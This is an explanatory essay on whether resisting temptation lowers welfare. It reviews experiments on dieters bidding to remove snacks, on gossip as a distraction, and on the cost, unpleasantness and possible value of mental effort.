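Raio and Glimcher (2021), in *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*, measured how much people would pay to avoid a temptation. In five studies, they recruited dieters in and around New York University and asked them not to eat beforehand (for three to four hours in the first four studies). The dieters rated 20 foods for taste, healthiness and temptation. For each person, Raio and Glimcher then picked one snack that was very tempting and bad for the diet, and another that was healthy and hardly tempting.

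In the first four studies, each dieter received $10 and said how much of it she would pay to have the tempting snack replaced by the other one for half an hour. She made her first bid before the snack was in the room. An experimenter then brought it in, and she bid again every two or three minutes for 30 minutes, for 10 or 15 bids in total. Each bid had a 2% chance of being the one that counted. When a bid counted, the dieter drew a random price between $0 and $10. If her bid was at least as high, she paid that price and the snack was swapped. Otherwise she kept the money and the snack stayed. Because her bid didn't affect the price, she had no reason to bid more or less than the swap was worth to her. If none of the bids counted, as usually happened, she spent a final half-hour alone with the tempting snack.

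| Study | Dieters | Conditions | Average bid | Ate the snack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | No bonus or stress | $1.57 | 22% |
| 2 | 34 | Lost a $15 bonus if they ate it | $2.85 | None |
| 3 | 31 | Held a forearm in ice water for three minutes first | $3.38 | 23% |
| 4 | 31 | Both the $15 bonus and the ice water | $2.74 | None |
| 5 | 16 | Bid to avoid snacks of low, medium and high temptation | $1.16, $2.99 and $4.96 | Not reported |

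In Study 5, the dieters made 90 bids with no food in front of them, covering periods of 1 to 60 minutes near the food. One bid, drawn at random, counted at the end. Everyone stayed for the full hour whatever they bid, so the bids didn't include the value of leaving early. Dieters bid more when they would have to spend longer near the food and when the food was more tempting.

The dieters were willing to pay to avoid temptation, and they seem to have known in advance what it would be like. In Study 1, the average bid was $1.47 before the snack arrived and $1.58 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, bids also didn't rise over the half-hour, as they might have if resisting got steadily harder, though some people's rose and others' fell.

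It is harder to say whether the dieters wanted to avoid the struggle or to avoid giving in. A more tempting snack or a longer wait takes more resisting, but it also makes a dieter more likely to eat the snack, so the main result of Study 5 fits both explanations. The dieters also bid $1.16 on average to avoid a snack that barely tempted them. Some of that may have nothing to do with self-control. Raio and Glimcher had told them the purpose of the experiment, and acknowledge that this could have influenced the bids.

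The $15 bonus is more informative. Because the self-control cost in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula doesn't depend on what is at stake, a penalty for eating should leave the bid of a dieter who was going to resist anyway where it was, or lower it if the penalty makes the snack less appealing. It could increase the bids of people who would otherwise have eaten. But only about a fifth of the dieters in Study 1 ate the snack, and if people like them were responsible for the whole increase of $1.28 in the average, each would have had to bid almost $6 more. Fear of giving in explains the increase more easily. A dieter who thought she had an 8 or 9% chance of eating the snack would pay about that much extra to protect $15. (Having $15 at stake might also have made the half-hour more unpleasant, which would be a form of strain that the formula leaves out.)

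The effect of stress suggests instead that people pay to avoid the struggle. The stressed dieters in Study 3 bid more than twice as much as the dieters in Study 1, but almost the same share of them ate the snack. If bids had followed the actual risk of eating, they would have been about the same in both studies. The cold water and stress hormones may have made resisting more unpleasant, or stressed people may have trusted themselves less than they should have. Only about seven people in each group ate the snack, so the comparison is weak evidence, and Raio and Glimcher themselves call the stress result tentative. In Study 4, where the ice water did not raise the stress hormone cortisol, bids were no higher than with the bonus alone.

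Dieters in Studies 1 and 3 who later ate the snack had bid more than those who didn't. Raio and Glimcher take this as a sign that self-control fails when it costs too much. The same pattern would also appear if people who were likely to eat the snack knew it and paid to be protected. Raio and Glimcher say their task doesn't separate the cognitive cost of resisting from the personal and health costs of failing. Their "cost of self-control" is the total that a person will pay to be rid of a temptation, for any mix of reasons. Locking the snack in a glass box and seeing how much dieters still bid to remove it could help separate these reasons. A hungry dieter might still pay not to look at the snack, but she would be paying to avoid the craving, since she would no longer have to decide whether to eat.

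People who had been on their diets for longer bid less. This could mean that resisting gets easier with practice, which would give today's struggle some instrumental worth. It could equally mean that people who find resisting hard give up their diets early and so never become long-term dieters. Raio and Glimcher point out that following the same people over time would help settle the question.

### Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist

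In an experiment reported in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) gave some people the temptation they had asked to avoid, which made it possible to see whether they would resist it. This is hard to observe in ordinary life, because people who succeed in avoiding a temptation don't face it.

The experiment, run at New York University, used gossip as the temptation. At the start of each session, participants wrote down an incredible or strange thing that had happened to them, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter looked at it in front of the group and acted surprised. Participants then spent up to an hour on the dull task of watching a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, without warning, they were asked for the last number they had seen, and they earned $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read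 the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

Before the task, 120 participants ranked three arrangements: having no access to the story, having the choice of reading it, and being certain to see it and lose pay. Toussaert gave everyone a 50% chance of getting the choice regardless of their ranking, and otherwise made the arrangements they ranked higher more likely. Participants therefore had a reason to rank honestly, but many who ranked no access first still got the choice. She also asked them how likely they were to read the story, and offered $2 for correctly predicting whether someone with the same ranking would read it.

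Someone who can resist temptation but finds it a strain would rank no access first, the choice second and certain access last. Of the 120 participants, 43 (36%) gave this ranking, compared with about 8% if people had ranked at random. Toussaert then asked how much money they would give up, or how many extra minutes they would spend on the task, to get their preferred arrangement. If a preference counts only when the person would give up some money or time for it, the number falls to 28 (23%). Only three people ranked no access first and the other two arrangements equally, as someone sure she would give in would do.

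Of the 43 people who preferred to be without the temptation, only one predicted that a person like them would read the story. Of the 27 who then got the choice, 26 left it unread, whereas a quarter of the other participants who had the choice read it. If the 43 only wanted to avoid giving in, they were guarding against something that almost none of them expected and that almost never happened.

The amounts were small, however. Twenty-five of the 43 would pay anything to have no access to the story rather than a choice, and the average payment, with minutes converted into money, was 14 cents. That was close to what they could expect to lose in earnings, given their own estimates of how likely they were to read the story, so they may have paid because they feared giving in. Who paid more is better evidence. People who were at least somewhat interested in the story paid 20 cents on average to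 remove it, and people who weren't paid 7 cents. Those who were less sure that they would resist paid no more than the others, and seemed to pay less once Toussaert took their interest in the story into account. If fear of giving in were the reason, they should have paid more. She advises caution because there were only 43 people.

If these participants wanted to avoid the struggle of resisting, the reason may have been distraction more than discomfort. Among people with no access to the story, 52% got all five answers right, compared with 32% of those who had the choice. After adjusting for the fact that people who wanted no access tended to do better anyway, the gap was about 19 percentage points, although the study was too small to measure it precisely. The people with the choice also averaged about 0.4 fewer correct answers, worth 80 cents, several times what the 43 were willing to pay.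 If someone asked for the story to be out of reach so that she could concentrate, the struggle would have harmed her mainly by disrupting her work and reducing her earnings.

If resisting temptation lowers welfare in either way, then, as Toussaert points out, a ban on smoking in public places could benefit a former smoker who would never have relapsed, much as the hamburger tax helped a diner who never ordered a hamburger.

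It is unclear how far this extends beyond gossip. The participants made all their decisions within two hours, in a laboratory with no other distractions, and reading the story had an explicit price. Toussaert suggests that people may misjudge themselves and give in more often when temptations are further off and life is less predictable. Raio and Glimcher's dieters, about a fifth of whom ate the tempting snack when no bonus was at stake, may be closer to those conditions.

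### People who wanted to keep the temptation

Of Toussaert's 120 participants, 54 ranked having no access to the story first, but 41 ranked having a choice whether to read it first. Of those 41, 25 ranked no access second and having to read it last. The diner who crosses town for the chance to refuse a hamburger has the same ranking, which Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can't produce.

Most of the 25 did not plan to read the story. Only 3 expected someone like them to read it, and 2 of the 21 who got the choice did. On the face of it, they wanted a temptation nearby, intended to turn it down and then did so.

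This preference doesn't show that they valued self-control. They may have wanted to keep their options open in case the task turned out to be unbearable, which is the usual economic explanation for preferring larger menus. They may have resented having the matter decided in advance, or they may not have been tempted at all and seen no reason to give up the option. Toussaert didn't ask whether they valued refusing. The preference was also weak. Only 10 of the 25 would pay anything to have the choice instead of no access, and the average payment was 7 cents. When Toussaert counts only preferences that people would pay for, 13 participants have this ranking, which is not reliably more than would be expected by chance.

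### What choices leave out

Gul and Pesendorfer could accept everything that Dekel and Lipman prove without changing their view. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) defends an approach in which a utility function represents what a person would choose, not what goes on in her head, and *Welfare without Happiness* (2007) takes the same approach to welfare. On this reading, a self-control cost of 3 means only that the menu with both dishes sits 3 points below the vegetarian dish on a scale built from her choices, and "cost" is a convenient label for that gap. If a model without a cost of resisting gives the same ranking of menus, it is another description of the same preferences. Because what she later orders is also a choice, economists can use Dekel and Lipman's test to decide between the models without asking her how she felt.

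This reply preserves the claim that, by the standard of her own choices, she is better off at the vegetarian restaurant. A friend deciding where to book can rely on that whichever model is right. But the value of a menu sums up all the lunches she thinks she might have there, so it doesn't show that a particular lunch, at which she wanted the hamburger and refused it, went worse for her than the same lunch with no hamburger on the menu. In the model with a varying *t*, that lunch is worth 10, and the whole loss comes from the days when she gives in. Anyone who says that the struggle itself made her day worse needs evidence about the struggle, or at least evidence like Toussaert's that she would pay to avoid it even when she is sure she will resist.

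Even that evidence has a gap. Suppose the diner takes real satisfaction in refusing a hamburger when someone else has chosen a restaurant that serves them, but none when she has chosen it herself, because refusing then feels contrived. Whenever she does the booking, she picks the vegetarian restaurant. When a colleague books the other place, she orders the vegetarian dish and is pleased with herself. Her bookings make the hamburger look like a pure loss, and her orders don't reveal her satisfaction because she eats the same thing at both restaurants. Letting her decide whether the colleague should book wouldn't help much, because she would then be arranging the temptation herself again.

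Bernheim and colleagues report a similar mismatch. They applied their method, which combines choices with reports of well-being, to some classic experiments on social preferences, meaning people's concern for how others fare. Standard choice-based methods, including those that use choices between menus, mismeasured welfare in these experiments. The errors might differ in size or direction for temptation, but the finding weakens the idea that economists can fully capture how choosing affects people by watching them choose between menus.

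Gul and Pesendorfer can consistently answer that any gain no choice could ever reveal falls outside what economists should mean by welfare. But that answer does little to help the colleague, who has to book a table for someone else and wants to know whether that person will enjoy lunch.

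## Is the unpleasant feeling of effort a loss or a signal about other losses?

We can't tell from a diner's choice of restaurant how it felt to want the hamburger and order the vegetarian dish. Most people would guess it was at least slightly unpleasant. Some psychologists think this kind of feeling is a signal that strengthens with the value of whatever else a person could be doing. If so, there may be no reason to subtract the feeling from a welfare score that already includes what she gave up.

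### The opportunity-cost model

In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) try to explain why some mental tasks feel unpleasant and why people get worse at them over time. They start by observing that some mental processes, mainly the executive functions, can serve only a few tasks at once. Executive functions include holding information in mind, suppressing an impulse and switching between tasks. Someone doing long division in her head can walk at the same time, but she can't also plan a holiday.

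Using these processes for one task therefore has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative she gives up. Kurzban and colleagues propose that the mind compares the costs and benefits of the present task with those of the next best use, and that a person experiences the result as the feeling of effort. The feeling then motivates her to withdraw some mental resources from the task.

*Feeling the force* illustrates the model with daydreaming, which is always available and immediately rewarding. A hard memory task has a higher opportunity cost than an easy one because it leaves less room for daydreaming. If the pay is fixed, the balance between pay and opportunity cost gets worse as the task goes on, and the model predicts that people will put in less effort, so their performance can drop even though nothing has run out.

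Psychologists disagree about why executive functions are so limited. Székely and Michael (2020), in *The Sense Of Effort*, review several explanations and defend a cost-benefit theory of their own. One explanation is that working memory holds only three to five items at a time. Another is that different tasks share representations in the brain, which makes learning efficient but causes interference when someone attempts several at once. Székely and Michael point out that neither explains why people try harder and perform better when the reward is larger. The opportunity-cost model does, because a larger reward for the present task makes the alternatives relatively less attractive.

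When the diner resists the hamburger, she uses executive functions to ignore the smell of grilling and to remember why she wanted the vegetarian dish. The next best use of her attention may be to follow her colleague's story, or it may be to give in, which would end the struggle and get her a hamburger. Kurzban and colleagues are concerned with competing uses of mental processes, so counting the hamburger itself as part of the forgone alternative extends their model a little. But the extension is natural, and it has the largest consequences for welfare.

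### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose the vegetarian dish's commitment utility of 10 consists of 2 for pleasure and 8 for health, while the hamburger's 4 consists of 5 for pleasure and −1 for health. By ordering the vegetarian dish, she gives up 3 in pleasure and gains 9 in health, so she is 6 better off than if she had given in. If her strain accurately measures the pleasure she gave up, an observer who subtracts another 3 for the strain counts that lost pleasure twice and wrongly concludes that she is only 3 better off.

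This mistake can make the better choice look worse. If a new chef raises the pleasure of the hamburger from 5 to 8, refusing it means giving up 6 in pleasure for the same 9 in health, so refusing is still better by 3. Subtracting a strain of 6 as well makes refusing look worse than giving in by 3. With a health gain of 9, this reversal happens whenever the forgone pleasure is between 4.5 and 9, so the mistake matters most for the temptations that are hardest to turn down.

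Under the opportunity-cost model, resisting can still involve a loss. If the diner missed her colleague's story because she was busy ignoring the hamburger, she lost something that isn't part of either dish's commitment utility, and a score should subtract it once. Toussaert found what may be a loss of this kind among people who did worse at a dull task when they had the option to read a piece of gossip. At the vegetarian restaurant, the diner would eat the same lunch and also hear the story, so she could have a good reason to pay to keep the hamburger off the menu even if the feeling of strain didn't itself count as a loss.

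### Pain is a signal too

A signal of a loss can also be a loss itself. When someone burns her finger, the pain makes her pull her hand away, but the pain is bad for her as well as the burn. A painkiller helps her even though it does nothing for the burn. Similarly, the discomfort of resisting a hamburger may be bad for the diner whatever it signals.

This reply refutes the claim that the feeling can't count because it is a signal, but it doesn't show that the discomfort is as large as the value it signals. Stubbing a toe can be agony and do no lasting damage, while some serious illnesses cause little pain. If ten minutes of discomfort lower her welfare by 0.5, a score should subtract 0.5, even when she gave up 3 in pleasure.

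| How an observer scores the refusal | Health gained | Pleasure forgone | Subtracted for strain | Advantage over giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the strain | 9 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Subtracts the strain at the size of the forgone pleasure | 9 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Subtracts only the discomfort | 9 | −3 | −0.5 | 5.5 |

To estimate how much the discomfort alone matters to her, we can imagine a pill that removes it and changes nothing else. She would still refuse the hamburger, give up the same pleasure and miss the same part of her colleague's story. The most she would pay for the pill is the estimate. If she would turn down a free pill, she may not mind the discomfort, or she may think that refusing the hamburger without discomfort would be worth less.

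The pill could also do harm in real life. If the feeling of effort does reflect better uses of her time, then a person who never had it might persist with things that weren't worth doing, much as people who can't feel pain may not notice an injury. The capacity for strain therefore has some instrumental value, but that doesn't make any particular episode pleasant.

### Does strain track what she gives up?

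The double-counting argument assumes that strain rises and falls with the value a person forgoes. Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, reject this assumption. They think people feel effort when they resist a signal that prompts some behaviour, such as hunger, pain, fatigue or temptation. In one of their examples, a person with a bad headache forces himself to finish his errands. Once he is home, his head hurts as much as before, but he no longer feels effort because he has stopped resisting the pain. Similarly, if the kitchen ran out of hamburgers, the diner would still crave one but would no longer feel the effort of resisting.

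Holton and Holton raise two objections to theories that explain effort as a signal of costs. One is that these theories need two different ideas of cost. Suppose someone reads a difficult book, worth 10 to her, when she could watch a television programme worth 5. Reading it takes effort at first. Then the book becomes gripping, its value rises to 15, and the effort disappears even though the programme is as good as before. Effort therefore seems to depend on how the present activity compares with the alternative.

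But suppose she is cycling up a steep hill to a party. The burden of the climb is 5 and the value of the party is 10. On the way, she hears that Beyoncé has turned up, which raises the party's value to 1,000. Cycling is now by far the better option, but the hill still takes effort. Here the effort seems to depend on the burden of the climb itself, however good the party is.

Holton and Holton's other objection is that people don't feel every cost as effort. A child who stops watching television to do homework misses the programme, and one who stops doing homework to watch television risks a telling-off. Both costs influence what the child does, but doing homework feels effortful and watching television rarely does. A theory of effort has to explain which costs people feel as effort, and they argue that calling effort a signal of cost doesn't explain this.

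Defenders of the opportunity-cost model can reply that it is about mental effort, so the hill example counts mainly against theories that also cover physical effort. Székely and Michael leave open whether their own theory could be extended to physical effort. Defenders can also reply that homework occupies executive functions and watching television mostly doesn't, which could explain why only the homework feels hard.

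Addiction is a more difficult case for the view that the unpleasant feeling of effort only signals other losses. When Parfit's addict resists a drug that would give him no pleasure, his strain can't be a signal of forgone pleasure. A defender could say that the addict forgoes relief from the craving. But that relief is valuable only because the craving is so unpleasant, and a measure of his welfare that left out the unpleasantness would leave out most of what was bad about the experience.

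If Holton and Holton are right, strain depends on how strongly an option pulls, which is closer to its temptation utility than to how much the person would enjoy it. Subtracting the strain then doesn't necessarily count any loss twice. Holton and Holton rely mainly on imagined cases, but an experiment could test how much the strain overlaps in practice with losses already in the score. It could offer people foods they crave but don't much enjoy, and foods they enjoy but don't crave, and compare how much effort it takes to refuse each.

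They also doubt that the feeling of effort is a signal at all. Evolution may have produced it as a side effect, with no function of its own. In that case, the strain wouldn't indicate other losses, but it would still matter to the person feeling it if it felt bad.

### Does resisting use something up?

An older theory holds that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. According to *The Role of Motivation, Glucose and Self-Control in the Antisaccade Task*, people who do two self-control tasks in a row usually perform normally on the first and worse on the second, and roughly 80 studies seemed to support this. Székely and Michael describe an experiment by Schmeichel in which some people had to write without using common letters while others wrote freely. The first group was then worse at repeating strings of digits in reverse order.

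If resisting temptation depletes a supply of self-control, resisting at lunch can make it harder to resist at dinner. Suppose refusing the hamburger makes the diner 10 percentage points more likely to give in to a dessert in the evening, and giving in would leave her 6 worse off. The expected loss of 0.6 would be one of Fennell's erosion costs, and the strain at lunch might serve as a warning of it. A score should still subtract the 0.6 only once, whether the loss is counted at lunch or at dinner.

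The evidence for depletion has become much weaker. A 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Martin Hagger and colleagues supported the effect, but in 2016 Hagger and colleagues reported a replication in which 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people and the average effect was close to zero. Székely and Michael write that such replication attempts raise considerable doubts about depletion, and the 2025 paper *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* describes the theory as influential but under intense scrutiny. Short laboratory tasks can't rule out that a whole day of restraint wears people down, but they give no good reason to count any loss from depletion when someone has refused one hamburger.

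Some researchers proposed that the supply was glucose, the sugar the brain uses as fuel. Székely and Michael cite evidence that a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by perhaps 1% compared with rest, so it is hard to believe that people stop because they are short of fuel. The finding that larger rewards improve performance also counts against this theory, since offering more money doesn't supply glucose.

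A more recent proposal concerns waste instead of fuel. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that exerting mental control makes nerve cells release glutamate, a chemical that can be toxic when it builds up outside the cells and that the brain has to recycle, for example during sleep. They found that the brain responds to the build-up by making people less willing to exert effort, which could explain mental fatigue after a strenuous day. Holton and Holton call this account promising but are unsure it will hold up. They note that the build-up correlated strongly with people's willingness to do certain tasks but not with how effortful the tasks felt.

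If resisting does use up metabolic energy, the diner's strain may be a poor measure of how much. She could hold out easily all day and still be exhausted by the evening, or find a refusal very hard and recover at once. A welfare score would do better to count the later tiredness directly. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* makes a simple conversion from strain to loss look even less likely. It combines limits on energy, the pull of more pleasant tasks and bottlenecks in processing, and adds that the processing units responsible for effort weaken with use.

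### An intrinsic cost of self-control

Self-control might also be a loss in itself, apart from what a person gives up or uses up. In *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013) looked for such a loss by testing whether, among fifty Princeton students, those who avoid mentally demanding tasks also have weaker self-control.

Kool and colleagues measured how much the students avoided mental demands by having them choose between two patterned targets on a screen, in eight runs of 75 trials. Each choice revealed a number, and its colour determined whether the student had to say if it was odd or even, or if it was above or below five. The colour changed on 90% of trials with one target, so the student had to keep switching between the two rules, but on only 10% with the other. Nobody told the students about the difference, but as a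 group they chose the easier target more often.

The students also made 100 choices between an immediate sum, about $8 on average, and a sum 5% to 50% larger after two to ten weeks. They received one of their choices as a gift card. Finally, they filled in a 36-item questionnaire about self-control in everyday life.

Students who chose the easier target more often scored lower on the questionnaire (a correlation of −0.38) and chose the delayed money less often (−0.49). These correlations are moderate. How often students chose the easier target could account for about 14% of the variation in questionnaire scores and 24% of the variation in patience.

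Alongside this experiment, Kool and colleagues compared brain imaging studies. Earlier studies had linked activity in part of the prefrontal cortex to self-control, both in dieters choosing foods and in people choosing delayed rewards. Kool and colleagues reanalyzed data from two studies of mental effort and found that activity in the same regions predicted which tasks people would later avoid and how strongly effort reduced the brain's response to a reward.

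Kool and colleagues conclude that exerting self-control has an inherent cost. Some economic models instead locate the cost in the tempting reward that a person gives up, but Kool and colleagues argue that this wouldn't explain why patience is related to avoiding a rule-switching task with coloured numbers, which involves no temptation. The argument works less well against Kurzban and colleagues, whose model attributes the opportunity cost to everything else a person could do with her executive functions. Constantly switching rules would leave less room for those things too. For example, a student who especially enjoyed daydreaming might avoid the switching and also be unwilling to spend much thought on a gift card ten weeks away.

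If resisting is a loss in itself, then a welfare score should subtract something for it on top of the forgone pleasure, the missed conversation and any later tiredness. The experiment can't show how much to subtract, because Kool and colleagues measured what students chose, not how they felt, and a correlation of −0.49 can't be converted into units of welfare. A third trait, such as being easily bored, may also have made some students both less patient and less willing to switch rules.

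### How unpleasant is mental effort?

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) examined the feeling itself by combining 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people. The tasks ranged from sorting short sounds to flying a simulated mission and operating on patients. Each person did one or more tasks and, after each one, filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire about how demanding the task was. One item asks how hard people had to work to achieve their level of performance, and another asks how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they were.

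Tasks that took more effort were more unpleasant. On scales from 0 to 100, each extra point of average effort went with 0.85 more points of negative feeling. David and colleagues tested 15 characteristics of the tasks and the people that might have changed this relationship, including education, work experience, feedback, and whether people could make their own decisions. Only the continent made a significant difference, and the relationship was weaker but still clear in studies from Asia. David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive.

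They ask why, in that case, millions of people play chess. Their preferred answer is that people enjoy chess despite the effort, because the rewards of winning and improving outweigh it. Likewise, the diner might leave the restaurant pleased with herself even if the strain was the worst part of her lunch.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, argue that this conclusion is premature because the effort item measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think. This objection is serious because a difficult task may well make people feel insecure and discouraged, even if thinking hard is pleasant when it goes well. Grund and colleagues add that the studies may not have included thinking that people began on their own initiative, for which theories of intrinsic motivation predict the opposite relationship.

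David and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They compared group averages, so the results don't show that a person feels worse whenever she tries harder. People may also have felt bad first and inferred from this that the task was effortful. Most participants received the same pay however demanding their task was, so those with harder tasks may have felt underpaid. David and colleagues can't rule out that effort feels bad only when the reward is too small for it, which would fit the opportunity-cost model well.

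None of the tasks involves refusing something tempting, so it would be a mistake to convert the diner's effort rating of 40 into a loss of 34 points of happiness. The average negative feeling across all the tasks was only about 35 out of 100, and it came from activities such as surgery and flight simulation, which have little in common with ordering lunch.

Effort and discomfort can also move in opposite directions. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both during a demanding memory task. The two ratings were strongly related, but changes in one had a correlation of only 0.46 with changes in the other. As the task went on, effort ratings tended to fall and discomfort ratings tended to rise. Discomfort, but not effort, predicted whether people would be willing to repeat the task. Asking the diner how hard it was to refuse the hamburger is therefore a poor substitute for asking how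 bad it felt.

### Effort as a neutral cost

Others deny that effort is unpleasant in itself. *Neuroscience News' Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion* summarizes *Do people really avoid effort?*, a 2026 opinion paper in *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews* by Nathalie André, Roy Baumeister and colleagues. (Baumeister was one of the main proponents of the depletion theory.) They argue that people avoid *wasted* effort, meaning effort that achieves nothing or isn't worth the result, and that spending effort is otherwise neutral, like spending money.

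Ten-month-old babies who have watched an adult persevere with a difficult task try harder to solve a problem themselves, and children of about six smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. André argues that neither would happen if effort were intrinsically aversive. She also points out that animals and adults prefer the option that takes less effort only when the rewards are the same, and that busy people are happier than idle ones, even when someone else has made them busy.

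This evidence is weaker than André suggests. People put up with unpleasant things when the reward is large enough, so their willingness to make an effort doesn't show that effort feels neutral. The babies' persistence doesn't show how they feel, and the older children smile after they have succeeded, when the effort is over. David and colleagues could explain the smiles the same way they explain chess. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to measure how people feel during effort that they have chosen and consider worthwhile.

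A neutral cost still uses up a resource. Someone who pays $10 for a good lunch may not mind paying, but she can't spend the $10 on anything else. If effort is like money, a score should ignore how a worthwhile refusal feels but still subtract the value of whatever else the diner could have done with her attention. The opportunity-cost model implies nearly the same thing. André's view also predicts that a diner who struggles and then orders the hamburger should feel worse about the struggle than one who holds out, because the first diner's effort was wasted.

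## Can effort add value?

Effort may add value, even though people tend to avoid it. Given two tasks with the same pay, people usually choose the easier one, and they often accept a smaller reward to avoid work. But they also tend to value a thing more when they have worked for it, and they sometimes choose an activity because it is hard. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews the evidence for both tendencies. Mountaineers say they value climbing because it is so hard. People who build a piece of IKEA furniture will pay more for it than for the same piece built by an expert, although standard economics predicts that they would want a discount for their labour.

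Inzlicht and colleagues define effort as the intensity of the mental or physical work a person puts into reaching a goal. It differs from difficulty, which is a property of the task. The diner's strain includes both her effort to ignore the smell of grilling and the craving itself, which just happens to her. Evidence that effort can be valuable therefore applies to only part of her strain, and it gives no reason to think that the craving does her any good.

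### How effort could become valuable

The psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that people and animals learn to value effort, a process he called learned industriousness. If larger rewards regularly follow hard work, the feeling of effort comes to predict a reward, much as a bell can predict food. Effort then becomes rewarding, or at least less unpleasant. In research described by Inzlicht and colleagues, rats that had to press a lever hard for food later persisted longer at running down a runway than rats that only had to press lightly. Students and children rewarded for demanding tasks also persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones.

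People in such studies might only have learned that good performance earns rewards. *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022) tested this by tying the reward on a memory task to effort, which the researchers estimated from cardiovascular measurements. Participants then chose how demanding their maths problems would be, knowing they would earn nothing more. Those who had been rewarded for effort chose harder problems. The effect was reliable overall across one laboratory experiment with 121 people and five online experiments with 1,457. In a later experiment with 194 people, *The pleasure of effort* found that after this kind of training, a muscle used in smiling responded more strongly following unrewarded effort. But because the response came after the effort, it may reflect pleasure at having finished.

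Someone who chooses a harder task may find it less burdensome than other people do, without finding the effort rewarding. In the experiments in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, people strongly preferred the easy task overall. Those who occasionally chose the difficult one, especially when it might pay more, seem to have been people whose performance suffered less from the difficulty. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* reports that people who enjoy thinking feel some relief when they avoid a hard task, but less than others do. Learning to be industrious might therefore lower the diner's self-control cost from 3 to 1 without making resistance a benefit.

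Effort can also add value through justification after the fact. People who worked hard to join a group tend to like it more than people who got in easily. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people find it uncomfortable to believe they worked hard for something worthless, and they remove the discomfort by deciding that it was worth the work. The effect weakens when people are paid enough, because the pay already explains their effort. Self-perception theory explains the same findings without assuming discomfort. On this account, people notice how hard they worked for something and infer that they must like it.

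Neither explanation works well for locusts, which, like rats, pigeons and starlings, also value food more after a harder time getting it. Researchers who study animals therefore suggest that effort leaves the animal in a worse state, which makes the same food seem better by contrast. On this account, the effort is still just as unpleasant, and any gain comes from enjoying the food more.

Effort can also teach people about their own abilities. In Hidden Brain's *Doing it the Hard Way*, Inzlicht recalls a hike in Turkey that he expected to last two to four hours. It took more than six and felt like torture. He concluded that he was tougher than he had thought, which an easy walk on the beach wouldn't have taught him. Bénabou and Tirole's dieters likewise judge their willpower by what they have done. But effort can also make people doubt themselves. *Interest and effort in learning and performance*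 reports that learners often take effort as a sign that they lack ability. A diner who struggles for ten minutes before ordering the vegetarian dish might decide that her will is strong because she held out, or weak because she found it so hard.

Finally, effort can be better than boredom. Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht studied this in *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?* (2023). Inzlicht told Hidden Brain about an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between making a little effort and doing nothing for ten seconds. They preferred the effort, even after they had tried both. This is little evidence about resisting a hamburger at lunch, because the alternative there is eating it rather than doing nothing.

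### Does the effort gain value, or the result?

These mechanisms differ in what they make more valuable. Justification and contrast raise the value of the result, while learned industriousness makes the effort itself rewarding. Inzlicht and colleagues express the difference in a formula for the expected value (EV) of making a given amount of effort:

$$EV(\text{effort}) = \sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{effort}) \times \text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i) \;+\; \text{Value}(\text{effort})$$

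The sum adds the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In most models, the last term is only the disutility of effort. If effort adds to the value of the result, each outcome gains a bonus of *w* × effort × Value(outcome), where *w* is the weight the person gives to effort. If effort is valuable in itself, the last term becomes the reward of effort minus its disutility, which can be positive.

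Suppose refusing the hamburger takes 3 units of effort and has a self-control cost of 3, and *w* is 0.1. With a bonus for the result, the vegetarian dish is worth 10 + 0.1 × 3 × 10 = 13. Subtracting the cost leaves 10, so having the hamburger on the menu does her no harm. If the dish were worth 20 to her because of her health, the bonus would be 6 and the lunch would be worth 23 after subtracting the cost, so she would be better off with the hamburger on the menu. In this version, the bonus for resisting grows when more is at stake, while the self-control cost stays the same.

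But multiplying by the value of an outcome requires a meaningful zero, and commitment utility doesn't have one. Adding 100 to the commitment utility of both dishes wouldn't change her choice of restaurant, but it would raise the bonus from 3 to 33. We can't tell from her choices between menus which bonus is right.

The two versions also have different implications for failure. If the effort itself is rewarding, a diner who struggles and then orders the hamburger still gets that reward. If effort instead magnifies outcomes, it makes success more satisfying and failure more disappointing. Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence in existing research that effort adds value to its result than that it is valuable in itself. Most of the evidence is therefore about how much the diner might like the vegetarian dish after a struggle, not whether the struggle was good for her.

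### Valuing a mug before and after the climb

The effect of effort on value also depends on whether the effort is still to come or already done. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman, in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value* (2025), had 91 people choose repeatedly between money and a mug worth 15 złoty (about $4). The mug came with a climb of 45, 75, 115, 175 or 270 steps, and the money came with no effort. The researchers adjusted the amount of money after each choice to find the sum at which a person valued the two options equally.

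Some participants decided whether to climb the steps for the mug. Others were told that they already owned it because they had climbed the steps, and decided whether to keep it. For some participants, the whole scenario was hypothetical. The rest first climbed 270 steps on a machine, saw the real mug, and received the outcome of one of their choices.

| When they decided | Effect of more steps, imaginary mug and climb | Effect of more steps, real mug and experience of climbing |
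|---|---|---|
| Before the climb | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| After the climb | −0.06 | 0.10 |

A negative number means that more steps made people less likely to choose the mug. Effort increased the mug's value only when people looked back after doing some climbing.

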